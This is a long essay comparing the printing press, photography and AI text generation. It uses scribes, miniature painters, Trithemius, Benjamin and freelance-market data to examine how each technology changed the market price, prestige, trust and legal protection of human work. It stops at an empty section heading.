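# The printing press, photography and generative AI: how machines that copy, depict and compose change the value of writing

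## What printing, photography and AI text generation each replaced

Printing with movable type, photography and AI text generation each let a machine do work that people had until then done by hand. Johann Gutenberg opened his printing shop in the German city of Mainz around 1450. The French painter Louis-Jacques-Mandé Daguerre showed his photographs to the Académie des Sciences in Paris in January 1839. OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request, in November 2022. People who wonder what will happen to human writing have drawn opposite lessons from the two older inventions. They disagree partly about the history, but much of the disagreement comes from treating the three machines as if they did the same job and from using the word "value" to mean several things.

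### The press and the scribe

Before printing, every book in Europe was a manuscript, a text written by hand. Scribes copied books for pay or as a religious duty. Monasteries did most of this work until the twelfth century, when the new universities and a growing class of lay readers began to want more books than monks could supply. *The Transition from Manuscript to Printed Book* (Rasmussen, 1962) describes the trade that grew up in response. One workshop copied the text, another added the rubrics (headings and other text in red), a third painted the decoration, and a bookseller sold the finished volume or rented it out.

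In Paris the university supervised the stationers, the dealers who employed scribes, and a board of stationers and professors answered for the accuracy of every copy. Scribes worked from a carefully chosen master text, the exemplar, which the stationer divided into sections and hired out one section at a time. Each section was called a *pecia*, or piece. If an exemplar had twenty pieces, twenty scribes could at best finish twenty copies in the time one scribe needed for one. Every piece had a known length, so scribe and stationer could also agree on pay before work began. Copying was already an organised, productive industry with piece rates and quality control. About two thousand manuscripts of Aristotle survive from the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries alone.

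A printer sets metal letters into a page, inks them and presses sheets against them. Setting a page takes longer than writing it out once, but each further copy takes little more than the material and a pull of the press, and every sheet carries the same words. A scribe began the Giant Bible of Mainz on 4 April 1452 and signed it fifteen months later, on 9 July 1453, according to the Library of Congress' *A Little Note About A Giant Bible* (2025). At about the same time, Gutenberg's shop had four typesetters working simultaneously on different parts of its own Latin Bible, and by 1455 it had published some 160 to 180 copies, according to the Morgan Library's *Gutenberg Bible*. One early printer boasted that a shop could produce more in a day than a scribe could in a year. Paul Needham and Eric White, whose exhibition text appears in the University of Oxford's *The Gutenberg Bible*, think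 that ratio is about right.

The ratio compares only pages, however, and a printer benefits from it only if he can find hundreds of buyers for the same text. So the first printers mostly chose works that had already done well in manuscript. They saw the press, in Rasmussen's words, "simply as a convenient technical device" for multiplying the texts most in demand. The press replaced the scribe but not the author, and it did not take over every stage of making a book. Heinrich Cremer, vicar of a church in Mainz, finished the rubrication and binding of one copy of Gutenberg's Bible on 15 August 1456, more or less as he would have done for a manuscript.

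Gutenberg was the first in Western Europe to print with movable metal type, but the Library of Congress cites evidence of it in Korea nearly a century earlier. Historians call a book printed in Europe with movable type before 1501 an incunable. The British Library's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue* listed 30,596 editions in October 2024, including a few from the sixteenth century. Rasmussen used a higher count of more than 37,000 editions and assumed an average of 400 copies each, which gives over 14.5 million books in fifty years. The same average gives about 12 million for the British Library's list. Both totals depend on the estimate of 400 copies, but their order of magnitude is probably right.

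### The camera and the portrait

Draughtsmen had long used the camera obscura, a box with a lens that projects the scene in front of it onto a sheet of glass. Daguerre found a way to make the image permanent. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Daguerre (1787–1851) and the Invention of Photography* describes the process, which he made public on 19 August 1839 in return for a pension from the French state. The operator polished a silver-plated sheet of copper, made it sensitive to light with iodine vapour, exposed it in the camera, developed it in mercury fumes and fixed it with salt water or a chemical solution. This produced a single, extremely detailed picture, called a daguerreotype, and the process gave no way to print copies from it.

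The daguerreotype depicted without copying, the reverse of the press. Photography on paper did both, since a photographer could make many prints from one negative, and it began to replace the daguerreotype in the early 1850s. Daniel (2004), in *The Daguerreian Age in France*, reports that daguerreotypes had almost disappeared from France by 1860.

The camera took over much of the work of recording how people and things looked. People who had needed a painter or draughtsman for a likeness could now go to a photographer's studio. American daguerreotypists invited celebrities to sit for them and hung the portraits in their windows to attract the public. The Library of Congress' *The Daguerreotype Medium* quotes their offer of a "truthful likeness". Photography could also replace some scientific illustration. Daguerre photographed shells and fossils, and a journalist who saw his picture of a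 dead spider, taken through a microscope, wrote that one could study its anatomy from the plate as in nature.

Daniel estimates that photographers made many millions of daguerreotypes in little more than a decade and a half. That figure overstates what painters lost, since many of the sitters could probably never have paid a painter. Photography also could not replace every kind of painting. A photographer in 1850 needed a subject in front of the lens for the length of the exposure, which ruled out imagined and historical scenes. Photography therefore competed directly with portrait painters, but much less with painters of biblical subjects.

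### The language model and the writer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It produces new text by making these predictions one after another. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a conversational model that follows an instruction and answers in detail, and offered it free of charge at first. A shopkeeper can type in a few facts about a kettle and get a product description within seconds.

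A printing press needs a finished text and a camera needs a scene, but a language model can write the text from just a description of what the user wants. It can therefore replace writers, or at least those whose clients mainly want serviceable text.

Freelance marketplaces give some of the clearest early evidence, because clients there buy writing one job at a time and can stop at once. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes an analysis in which postings for work that ChatGPT can largely take over fell by about 24 percent relative to other jobs. Postings for real estate texts and "about us" pages for company websites were among those that fell most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers one study that found a 30 percent fall in demand for writing jobs, and another that found freelancers offering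 writing-related services got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. These findings need not conflict, because postings measure what clients ask for, while the smaller figures measure outcomes for freelancers, who may have found other work to bid on.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, sorted more than 36,000 conversations into the same categories as the postings. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations and about 1.3 percent of the postings. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. That period begins some months after ChatGPT's release, so the figure leaves out any earlier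 drop.

They do not conclude that ChatGPT simply replaced the freelancers. Of the 63 kinds of work they compared, 43 fitted the expected pattern, in which work that people take to ChatGPT loses ground on Upwork and other work gains. The other 20 did not, and the ChatGPT and Upwork data do not follow the same customers. The evidence is also mostly about short commercial copy and translation, so little can be inferred from it about novelists.

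A person is nearly always involved when AI composes text, so the useful distinction is who worded it. Text is AI-generated if a language model worded it, even if a person edited it afterwards, and AI-assisted if a person worded it while using AI for tasks such as research, outlining or proofreading. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for its self-publishing service draw nearly the same line. Publishers must declare AI-generated text to Amazon, even after "substantial edits", but need not declare AI assistance. A draft that a person wrote and a model then rephrased throughout is harder to classify. Amazon lets authors use AI tools to "refine" their own text without declaring it, yet many of the final words may be the model's.

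### Five meanings of "value"

When someone predicts that human writing will gain or lose value, the prediction may concern any of five things.

The plainest kind of value is market price, what a reader pays for a copy or a client pays for the work. Prestige is the standing that a text and its maker have in other people's eyes. It often goes with a high price, but in the first printing shops a more expensive copy was not always bought for prestige. Printers sold some books on paper and, for more money, on vellum, which is prepared animal skin. Needham, in *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries*, connects vellum partly with dignity and permanence. But printers also used vellum for the Latin grammar of Donatus, a humble schoolbook, whose buyers were paying for sturdiness because schoolmasters handled their copies all day and paper would not have lasted.

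Trust is the reader's confidence that a text is accurate and that it is what it appears to be. The board of professors and stationers in Paris existed to protect accuracy. Legal protection mainly means copyright, the right to stop others from reproducing a work. The last sense of value is the worth of writing to the person who does it, which may be large even when nobody else reads the result. A monk who copied a psalter as a devotion had a reason to do it that did not depend on buyers.

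Suppose a novelist who used to write one book a year has a language model word her books, edits the output, and publishes six a year. Amazon will sell them if she declares the AI-generated text, so her income may well rise, but her legal position gets worse. Under the American rule, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, and with current technology writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control to count as the author. The courts have left the requirement of a human author in place. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had sought copyright for a picture made by his program. A rival could therefore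 reprint, without the novelist's permission, any passage she left as the model wrote it.

Heavier editing would improve her legal position but would not change how Amazon classifies the books. The U.S. Copyright Office judges case by case whether a person's contribution amounts to authorship, while Amazon considers only where the wording came from.

Her readers' trust depends on what she tells them. Amazon's guidelines require her to inform the company but not the buyer. In *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, a comment on a book whose authorship was disputed, the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, argues that readers feel cheated when they learn that a supposedly human book is AI-generated. The Guild has an interest here, since it promotes its own "Human Authored" certification mark, but she does risk losing readers' trust. She might also enjoy the work less because she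 misses writing sentences, or more because she is glad to be rid of it.

### Four forecasts

Predictions about AI-generated text fall into four main groups. Some people expect handwriting and writing by human authors to become rarer and more respected. Others expect machine-made text to become an art of its own, with its own standards and recognised makers. Some think the difference between human and machine writing will fade until readers no longer ask how a text was made. Others expect the abundance of cheap text to lower the value of all writing, including what people write themselves.

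## The view that hand work becomes rarer and more prized

Handwriting is the best precedent for the forecast that human writing will become rarer and more prized. By 1500 the press did most book copying, but people still wrote by hand when it mattered who had held the pen, as in a love letter or the signature on a contract. On this view, language models will take over composing product descriptions and routine reports, as the press took over copying, and readers will value the much smaller amount of text that people still compose more highly because somebody took the trouble to write it.

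The forecast is that hand work will become both rarer and more prized, but the first could happen without the second. Scribes could lose their trade without anyone admiring handwriting more than before. There is strong evidence that handwritten books became rarer, but the evidence that people came to prize them more is patchier, and some of it comes from witnesses with a business to defend.

### Trithemius in praise of scribes

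The best-known defence of handwriting against the press is *In Praise of Scribes* (*De laude scriptorum*), by Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the Benedictine monastery of Sponheim in western Germany. He wrote it after Gerlach von Breitbach, the abbot of Deutz, asked him in 1492 for something that would encourage the monks there to go on copying (Benecchi, 2024, *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*). The book has sixteen short chapters, and the Mainz printer Peter von Friedberg published it in 1494.

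Trithemius praised scribes in print, and he did not object to printing itself. He wrote nineteen of the fifty-three editions that Friedberg produced. He built up the library at Sponheim from 48 books to about two thousand, many of them printed, and Purple Motes' *Trithemius on printing, scribes, and reason* quotes him calling the new art "marvelous". Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, counts him among its most vigorous advocates. He was criticizing monks who asked why they should wear themselves out with a pen when the press could fill a library for a modest sum. Trithemius thought this was an excuse for laziness and gave four replies.

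Trithemius began with durability. He said that writing on parchment could last a thousand years, whereas a printed book, being paper, would do well to last two hundred. He left later generations to judge, and copies of his own 1494 edition have already outlasted that estimate by more than three centuries. The comparison was also lopsided because, as Schmitz points out in *Oltre Benjamin*, most fifteenth-century manuscripts were on paper too, and printers issued some books on parchment. Professional scribes did mostly use parchment, so Trithemius had a point about the kind of copying he wanted from monks, but his argument concerned the material, not whether the text was handwritten or printed.

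He also thought manuscripts more beautiful, because printers usually neglected spelling and ornament. He valued decoration because it drew people in to read, but he valued accuracy more and said he would rather own a correct book than a handsome one. He was scathing about scribes of his own day who understood what they were copying but were too lazy to copy it properly. This weakens his case for manuscripts considerably, because it implies that a book's merit comes from the care taken in making it, and a printer can take care too.

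His third reply was that however many books were printed, a scribe would always find something unprinted that deserved copying, and was free to copy it because he did not work on a printer's terms. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* takes him to mean that monks should preserve obscure works that nobody could profitably print. Poets and newswriters proved him right for two centuries. But his argument applies poorly to AI-generated text, because a language model, unlike a printer, can word a text for a single reader at almost no cost, so hardly any text is too unprofitable for it. A person would need some other advantage, such as having seen something that nobody has yet written down.

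### Copying as a discipline

Trithemius wrote most about what copying did for the monk. He started from the Rule of Saint Benedict, which says that monks are truly monks when they live by the work of their hands. Field labour would leave them too tired to sing the services, he argued, but they could copy in the hours between. Copying would use a monk's time well, increase his understanding, strengthen his devotion and earn him a reward in heaven. It would increase his understanding, Trithemius said, because writing makes us linger over the words and so imprints them more strongly on the mind.

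Trithemius saw that none of this depends on how good the press is. He wrote that the devoted scribe should not stop even if printers issued every book in the world. He told of a monk whose brethren opened his grave after many years and found the body reduced to bones, except for the three fingers with which he had held the pen. During his later years at Würzburg, Trithemius followed his own advice and had a scribe copy the printed edition of *In Praise of Scribes* back onto parchment.

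Heinzer (2021), in *Preaching with the Hands*, shows that praise for handwriting was much older than the press. Cassiodorus, a Roman statesman who founded a monastery in Calabria in the sixth century, told his scribes that they preached with their hands. Guigo, prior of the Grande Chartreuse, said the same to his Carthusian monks in the 1120s. In 1423, some thirty years before Gutenberg's Bible, the Paris theologian Jean Gerson wrote a treatise on the subject, and Trithemius borrowed from it. Monks honoured copying when it was the only way to get a book, so its scarcity cannot explain the honour. Benecchi also favours the reading that Trithemius was addressing fellow Benedictines, not the world at large.

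Writers responding to language models now argue, similarly, that writing is worth doing because it is a way of thinking. *Writing is thinking*, a 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, argues that scientists work out what their results mean partly by writing them up. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and found that the ChatGPT users struggled to quote accurately from the essays they had just handed in. The experiment was small and used brief set essays, however, and people also forget plenty of what they write unaided.

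The two arguments concern different kinds of hand work. Trithemius's monk copied somebody else's sentences slowly enough to absorb them, and a patient reader of a printed book could get some of the same benefit. A person who drafts an essay has to choose the claims and put them in order, and often discovers along the way that one of them is false. Someone who asks a model for the essay can skip that work. The modern argument is probably stronger, because a language model takes over more of the thinking than a press did.

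But neither argument gives readers a reason to pay more, and the benefit to the writer may not persuade many people to write. Trithemius's monks disliked his spending on books and his insistence on learning, and he resigned as their abbot in 1506.

### The scribes lose their trade

The best figures for the decline of the handwritten book come from a 2009 essay by Paul Needham, which History of Information's *From About 1440-1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* quotes at length. Some scribes recorded the date they finished a book, and an international committee of specialists in old handwriting has been cataloguing these dated manuscripts for decades. By the time Needham wrote, the committee had found about 10,400 from the fifteenth century, which he sorted into five-year periods.

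The count rose from 361 in 1426–30 to 688 in 1446–50, and kept rising after Gutenberg opened his shop, reaching 1,035 in 1466–70. It then fell to 800, 531, 389 and 309, the last in 1486–90. That was a 70 percent drop in twenty years, and it left the count lower than it had been sixty years earlier.

Needham compares this with the output of the presses. Some 325 to 350 editions printed in Europe by the end of 1469 survive today, including those known only from scraps in the bindings of other books. Printers produced more than 400 editions in 1470 and 1471, and nearly 800 more in the next two years. Printing rose just as hand copying fell, and he considers this stronger evidence of cause and effect than historians usually get. That seems right, because the timing is close and there is a simple explanation. Printed copies of the most-used texts were clear and cost less than commissioned manuscripts.

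Forecasts based on the first few years of a technology can be wrong. For almost two decades after printing began, scribes were busier than ever. An observer in 1470 who had only the manuscript figures would have concluded that the press was no threat to them.

The counts include only surviving books that a scribe dated, and scribes had many different reasons for adding a date. If they dated books less often in the 1470s, the counts exaggerate the fall, though this could hardly account for most of it. The counts leave out letters, accounts and legal papers, so they describe handwritten books and not handwriting in general. They also don't include prices, and they treat a prince's illuminated Bible the same as a student's notebook. Needham could not fully explain the earlier rise, although cheaper paper contributed to it, as did monastic reform in Austria and southern Germany.

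Not all the missing manuscripts were the work of professionals. Needham notes that before 1470 more and more people were copying books for their own use. About 250 fifteenth-century manuscripts survive of a Latin-German dictionary called *Vocabularius Ex quo*, and in many of them the copyist records that he was a student. Printers issued the dictionary in nearly four dozen editions. Students must have learned some Latin by copying it out, which is the benefit Trithemius had in mind, but many seem to have preferred to buy a printed copy.

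Prestige did not guarantee a scribe an income. Antonio Sinibaldi, one of the most admired scribes in Florence, copied a book of hours (a prayer book for lay people) that belonged to Lorenzo de' Medici, the city's ruler. In 1480 Sinibaldi complained that he had less work and little to live on. Schmitz warns that he was asking for a tax reduction and probably exaggerated. Even so, a Florentine official could be expected to believe him.

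### What people kept handwriting for

Rich patrons went on ordering manuscripts, sometimes of texts they could have bought in print. Kohler, Wakelin and colleagues, in *Unprinted*, describe the library of Margaret of Savoy, who in the 1470s commissioned a series of stories in German from a workshop that seems to have come together just for her. Most of these stories were already in print or soon would be, and the scribes used printed editions as their models. Her books often had a picture on every page, while the later printed versions had only a few woodcuts. In England, after William Caxton printed *The Dictes or Sayengis of the Philosophers* in 1477, a scribe copied the whole text by hand from the printed edition to make the copy that went to King Edward IV.

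In such books, handwriting became a costly choice for occasions when print was not good enough, as the forecast predicts. Workshops in Flanders, France and Italy were still making elaborate books of hours by hand in the late sixteenth century. Patrons of luxury manuscripts also readily used print for other purposes. The emperor Maximilian I owned a luxury manuscript of *Sigenot*, a tale about a giant, and carried a cheap printed copy on his travels.

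Handwritten books were not always more luxurious than printed ones, though. *Die Mörin*, a long satirical poem from 1453, appeared in print in 1512 with twenty-two fine woodcuts. In 1538 somebody copied that edition by hand and left out all the pictures, perhaps because the manuscript's owner just wanted the poem.

Handwriting was also useful because it reached few readers. Harold Love's *Scribal Publication in Seventeenth-Century England* (1993) describes a large traffic in handwritten texts long after printing had become normal. Some authors gave out copies of their work, scriveners (professional copyists) sold others, and readers copied what they liked into their own notebooks. People passed round John Donne's poems, political satires and parliamentary speeches in this way. Subscribers also paid for handwritten newsletters of domestic news, which English printers could not safely publish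 before 1641. Love argues that sharing such texts bound readers together, since each knew that the text was not meant for everybody.

Handwritten newsletters are good evidence that an older technique can keep a market of its own for two hundred years. But much of that market existed because the state watched the presses, and it shrank when the controls loosened. People read the newsletters for what they said about the court, and the handwriting mattered mainly as a sign that they might be frank. Human authors would have a comparable market only where AI companies or the law prevent models from writing something that people want to read.

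Letters and signatures come closer to what the forecasters have in mind, because the handwriting ties them to a particular person. England's Statute of Frauds of 1677 made certain contracts, including sales of land, unenforceable without a signed document. An American law of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal effect, so a buyer can now make a binding agreement with a click. Courts needed evidence that a particular person had agreed, and handwriting was for a long time the easiest way to get it.

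In *Handwriting in America* (1996), Tamara Thornton makes the argument that best supports the forecast. In the eighteenth century, she writes, a person's script mainly showed rank, sex and occupation, because writing masters taught one style to merchants and another to ladies. As print came to seem impersonal, people began to treat handwriting as an expression of the individual. Nineteenth-century teachers recommended penmanship to train character, collectors sought famous people's autographs, and graphologists claimed to read personality from the slope of a letter. On this account, the press gave handwriting a meaning it had not had when every book was a manuscript.

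The nineteenth century's esteem for handwriting is the closest historical precedent for the forecast that hand work will become more prized, but it took roughly three centuries to develop. It also rested partly on the mistaken belief that handwriting reveals character, for which controlled tests have found very little support. People may likewise come to value human prose for qualities, such as sincerity, that they cannot detect on the page. The esteem for handwriting also did little for anyone's wages. Clerks wrote by hand all day because offices had no faster way of making a record, and offices bought typewriters once they were available. The letters and diaries that carried personal meaning were mostly unpaid. If human authorship follows the same pattern, it could be widely cherished and still employ very few people.

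### Benjamin's aura and the standing of originals

Much of this debate uses terms from *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, a 1936 essay by the German critic Walter Benjamin. He wrote that even the most perfect reproduction lacks the original's "here and now", meaning its existence in one place and the history it has been through there. A painting has aged, changed hands and may have hung over an altar, but a photograph of it does not share that history. Benjamin called the missing quality the work's "aura", which includes the object's authority as evidence of its own past.

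People who expect human writing to gain in value often borrow Benjamin's word "aura", but he thought that mechanical reproduction wore the aura down by replacing a unique existence with many copies. He saw some political good in the loss, since it freed art from its old service to ritual.

Later writers made a more hopeful argument, which starts from one of Benjamin's own notes. He observed that a medieval picture of the Madonna was not yet "authentic" when it was made but became so over the following centuries. Nobody has reason to call a thing the original until there are copies to compare it with. John Berger, in *Ways of Seeing* (1972), said that the uniqueness of a famous painting now lies in its being the original of a reproduction, and he thought the reverence visitors felt was largely a response to its price. Bruno Latour and Adam Lowe, in *The Migration of the Aura* (2011), argued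 that a work is soon forgotten unless people copy it. A stream of imitations may therefore make people seek out the real thing.

Latour and Lowe's main example, however, both supports and weakens this view. Veronese painted *The Wedding at Cana* for the refectory of a monastery in Venice, and Napoleon's troops took it to Paris. A very exact facsimile now hangs in the refectory. They found that the copy, in the room and light Veronese had planned the picture for, had more of the aura than the painting in the Louvre. If they are right, a good enough copy can take the original's prestige as well as enhance it.

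Schmitz applies Benjamin's idea to fifteenth-century books but is cautious about how well it fits. Every manuscript is unique, but few are works of art, and a scribe's copy of Cicero was itself a reproduction. Still, some buyers clearly missed the individuality of handmade books and paid painters to decorate their printed copies so that no other copy would look the same. Printers also sold cheap, plain books to buyers who did not mind the uniformity.

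All of these buyers could see what they were paying for. The aura of a manuscript or a painting belongs to an object, but a novel usually reaches its readers as identical printed copies or as a file, which has no history of places or owners. For human-written text to acquire an aura, readers would have to attach it to a person's act of choosing the words, which they did not witness. This is why authors' organisations have turned to human-authored labels. Whether readers would pay to know that a person wrote the text has to be tested by experiment, because it cannot be inferred from the history of manuscripts.

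### Did connoisseurs really look down on print?

The most quoted evidence for the prestige of handwriting comes from Vespasiano da Bisticci, a Florentine bookseller who had supplied many of the manuscripts in the library of Federico da Montefeltro, the duke of Urbino. In his *Lives* of famous men of his time, Vespasiano wrote that every book in that library was written by hand, and that a printed one would have been ashamed to be in such company.

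The duke did own printed books, as Martin Davies showed in a 2007 essay whose title quotes, in Italian, Vespasiano's boast that there was not one in the duke's library. Vespasiano had reason to leave them out, because he earned his living selling manuscripts. *Da Vespasiano da Bisticci a Franz Renner e Bartolomeo Lupoto* (Böninger, 2020) publishes letters of December 1459 which show that he had a copy of Cicero's *De officiis* ready for a client in Venice and was waiting to hear whether to send several other volumes with it. Before printing, more books probably went from Florence to Venice than the other way. Afterwards the balance shifted, and Venetian printers sold to Florence.

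Other collectors seem to have behaved much as Federico did. In 1482 agents of a big Venetian printing company came to investigate its shop in Florence, which had been selling too freely on credit. One of the debtors was Braccio Martelli, a well-known collector of manuscripts, who owed eighteen gold florins. Federico and Martelli may still have seen a difference between manuscripts and printed books. The duke's great illuminated volumes were handwritten, and he meant visitors to admire them. But a taste for the finest manuscripts did not stop either man from acquiring printed books. The story of a connoisseur who would not have a printed book in the house comes from a man who had made his living selling manuscripts.

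In England the argument has been about poets. J. W. Saunders claimed in *The Stigma of Print* (1951) that Tudor gentlemen thought it beneath them to publish their verse. They showed it to friends in manuscript and left printing to professionals, who published because they needed the money and often apologised for doing so. Sir Philip Sidney fits this description, since his sonnets and his romance *Arcadia* were first printed after his death in 1586, both within five years. Saunders could also point to the many prefaces in which authors claim that friends talked them into publishing or that a printer got hold of a stolen copy.

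Steven May replied in 1980 with an essay on the "mythical" stigma of print. He pointed out that Tudor aristocrats published a good deal under their own names, including translations and religious works. Katherine Parr put her name to a printed book of prayers in 1545, while she was queen. May thought any embarrassment was about poetry, which serious people regarded as a pastime for the young. That objection faded too, and in 1591 James VI of Scotland published a volume of verse as the work of a king.

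May's examples make a general stigma hard to believe in. The apologetic prefaces are not good evidence for one, because authors copied the formula from one another, and a man who was truly ashamed of print could have left his poems unpublished. A narrower version of the claim holds up, since some gentlemen during and shortly after Elizabeth's reign did keep their lyrics out of the bookshops, and they may have liked belonging to a small circle of readers. Donne wrote in 1612 that he blamed himself for having "descended to print any thing in verse". The word "descended" supports Saunders's view, but "in verse" supports May's. Donne's collected poems were published in 1633, two years after his death, and had gone through seven editions by 1669.

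## The view that machine-made work becomes an art of its own

Printers competed with scribes to supply the same poems, but photographers ended up making something different from what painters made. Photography now has its own museum departments, market and famous names. People who expect a similar future for AI-generated text think it is still in its early years, when makers imitate the older medium and critics deny that the results are art. They expect that readers will eventually stop asking whether a work worded by a language model is as good as a novel, just as gallery visitors rarely ask whether a photograph is as good as an oil painting.

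The forecast relies heavily on this one precedent. Photography did become an art, but it took most of a century, and most of the painters whose trade it destroyed did not share in its success. Photographers also had to convince the courts that a picture taken with a machine had an author, which Americans who prompt AI models have so far failed to do for their output.

### Hertzmann's argument

Aaron Hertzmann makes the fullest case for this view in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018). He is a computer scientist at Adobe, which sells image software and AI image generators, so he has some professional interest in the answer. He finds a pattern in photography, film and computer animation. When a machine takes over work that only artists could do, some artists protest that it will end art. Tinkerers, part engineer and part artist, explore it anyway. They begin by imitating the older medium and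 only later discover what the new one does best. Early film-makers, for example, pointed a fixed camera at actors who gestured as if on a stage. Meanwhile, the older art moves towards things the machine cannot do.

Hertzmann expects people who use AI to make the new art, and he does not expect computers to become artists. He thinks art is something people do for other people, and he compares crediting a computer with a work of art to giving a present to a coffeemaker.

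Hertzmann's later version of the argument, *When Machines Change Art* (2022), separates the immediate effects on workers from the effects over decades. Within a few years of the first film with a soundtrack, in 1927, 20,000 musicians who played in cinemas had lost their jobs. Composers then found work writing for films, and recording created careers that nobody in 1927 could have imagined. Hertzmann argues that old roles shrink and are kept for special occasions, as live concerts have been, while the range of roles grows. He says he does not know whether recording raised or lowered the number of people who make a living from music.

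Hertzmann also asks readers to name an artistic tool that, decades later, we clearly regret having invented. He cannot think of one, and says that gimmicks such as Smell-o-Vision, which released odours during films, faded away by themselves. The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the people judging a tool decades later grew up with it. Hertzmann remarks that nobody much regrets the loss of the silhouette, the cheap cut-paper profile that photography replaced, but few people now alive have ever wanted one.

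### What happened to the portrait trades

Photography hit miniature painters hardest. A miniature was a portrait a few inches high, often in watercolour on ivory, that people carried or gave as a token of love. The Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London included more than 300 of them in 1830 and only 33 in 1870. Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, puts the number at over two hundred, by some thirty artists, in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. Nobody could yet buy a daguerreotype, so if the counts are comparable, the decline may have started before the camera arrived. Most of it came afterwards, though. Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, writes that miniatures were rare at the Academy by the late 1850s, and Quennell says they lost their popular appeal in the 1860s.

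Lester says many miniaturists had to make a living by colouring black-and-white photographs. According to *miniatures and photograph* (2007), a collector's essay, portraits painted over photographs now have their own collectors, but are collected as part of the history of photography.

Some families moved from painting miniatures to photography within a generation. Charles Jones Basebe, a Sussex-born miniaturist whose sitters included Prince Albert, exhibited until 1879. Orams and Simkin record in *Portraiture in Sussex* that he left his widow less than £300 when he died in 1880, and that four of his sons worked as photographers for at least part of their lives. Richard Buckner also began with miniatures in Sussex, but he moved on to large portraits of fashionable people and was reportedly earning more than £6,000 a year by the early 1860s. Two careers are weak evidence, but they are consistent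 with photographs replacing miniatures more easily than full-length oil portraits.

Painters also became photographers. In *Creative Photography*, Gernsheim (1962) says that former painters were by far the largest group among the leading early photographers of Britain and France, and names seven, including Gustave Le Gray and Charles Nègre. His list covers only people who did well out of the change, and leaves out the ordinary portrait painters who ended up running a high-street studio and those who gave up.

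Henri Le Secq trained as a painter, became one of the best French photographers of the early 1850s, and then gave up photography and went back to painting. In 1863 he wrote that photography "has killed portraiture especially, once the livelihood of the artist". "Killed" is too strong, given Buckner's income, but Le Secq was probably right about painters who lived by modest commissions.

Miniatures did come back in a small way. Enthusiasts founded a Society of Miniature Painters in 1896, which received a royal charter in 1904. In 1899 the magazine writer H. M. Tindall wrote that people no longer accepted a coloured photograph in place of a genuine miniature, because they now saw that "the two things are quite distinct". This looks like the hand-work revival that other forecasters expect for human writing, although a photographer was involved in it. Tindall was agreeing with Arthur Esme Collings,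 a photographer in Hove who had begun selling painted miniatures as a sideline, and the society had its headquarters at Collings's London studio.

### Delaroche's famous remark

Writers who compare AI with photography often quote the French painter Paul Delaroche, who supposedly said on first seeing a daguerreotype, "From today, painting is dead". Hertzmann's 2018 essay gives those words and the year 1839. His 2022 essay instead attributes "This is the end of art" to both Delaroche and the English painter J. M. W. Turner, in 1838. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024) takes the line from Hertzmann, and Gernsheim repeats it without a source. The earliest known printed version is in a popular French book on photography from the 1870s, published well over a decade after Delaroche died in 1856.

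Delaroche certainly wrote favourably about Daguerre's process in 1839, when François Arago, the scientist and politician who persuaded the French state to buy it, asked for his opinion. Delaroche replied that Daguerre had done "an immense service to the arts", because painters could now quickly collect studies that used to take them long labour. Le Secq, Le Gray and Nègre all studied under Delaroche.

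Some artists did fear photography, as Le Secq's complaint shows. But Delaroche's line is bad evidence that artists always panic and are always wrong, though people often use it that way.

### Three positions on photography

Hertzmann identifies three nineteenth-century views on whether photography was art. Many people thought that a picture made by a machine could not be art. Others thought photographs were useful to artists, for instance as reference, but not equal to drawing or painting. A third group compared photography with etching and lithography and thought it might eventually matter as much as painting.

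The poet Charles Baudelaire is the usual example of someone who rejected photography as art outright. In his review of the Paris Salon of 1859, he attacked the public for believing that art meant the exact reproduction of nature. He wrote that a vengeful God had answered the public's prayers and sent Daguerre as its Messiah. Rosson points out in *What Is AI Doing To Art?* that Baudelaire mocked both the belief that photographs were exact and the belief that they were art. Baudelaire called photography the refuge of failed painters and warned that if it were allowed to take over some of art's functions, it would soon supplant or corrupt art altogether.

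Baudelaire did accept photography as a humble servant of the arts and sciences, one that could fill a traveller's album or save crumbling ruins and manuscripts from oblivion. He compared it in this role with printing and shorthand, which had not created literature either. He would presumably have accepted a program that checks spelling, but objected to any machine that entered what he called the domain of the imaginary.

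Elizabeth Eastlake, an English critic, took the middle position in an unsigned essay for the *Quarterly Review* in 1857. She knew photography well, having sat for several early portraits and married the first president of the Photographic Society. She thought people expected the wrong thing of photography, whose business was "to give evidence of facts" with an impartiality possible only to "an unreasoning machine". The chemicals of her day responded strongly to blue and weakly to green and red, so skies came out blank and foliage nearly black. She argued that even a perfect process would lack an artist's power to select. Photography should therefore take over every task for which art had only been a means, such as recording a face or a building, and leave artists to their proper work. She also saw that people were sending one another photographs as a new form of communication that was "neither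 letter, message, nor picture".

Le Gray was among the most committed members of the third group. He wrote in the early 1850s that he hoped photography would take its place among the arts instead of becoming part of industry and commerce, but over the next few decades it became both an art and a commercial industry.

### From Pictorialism to the museum

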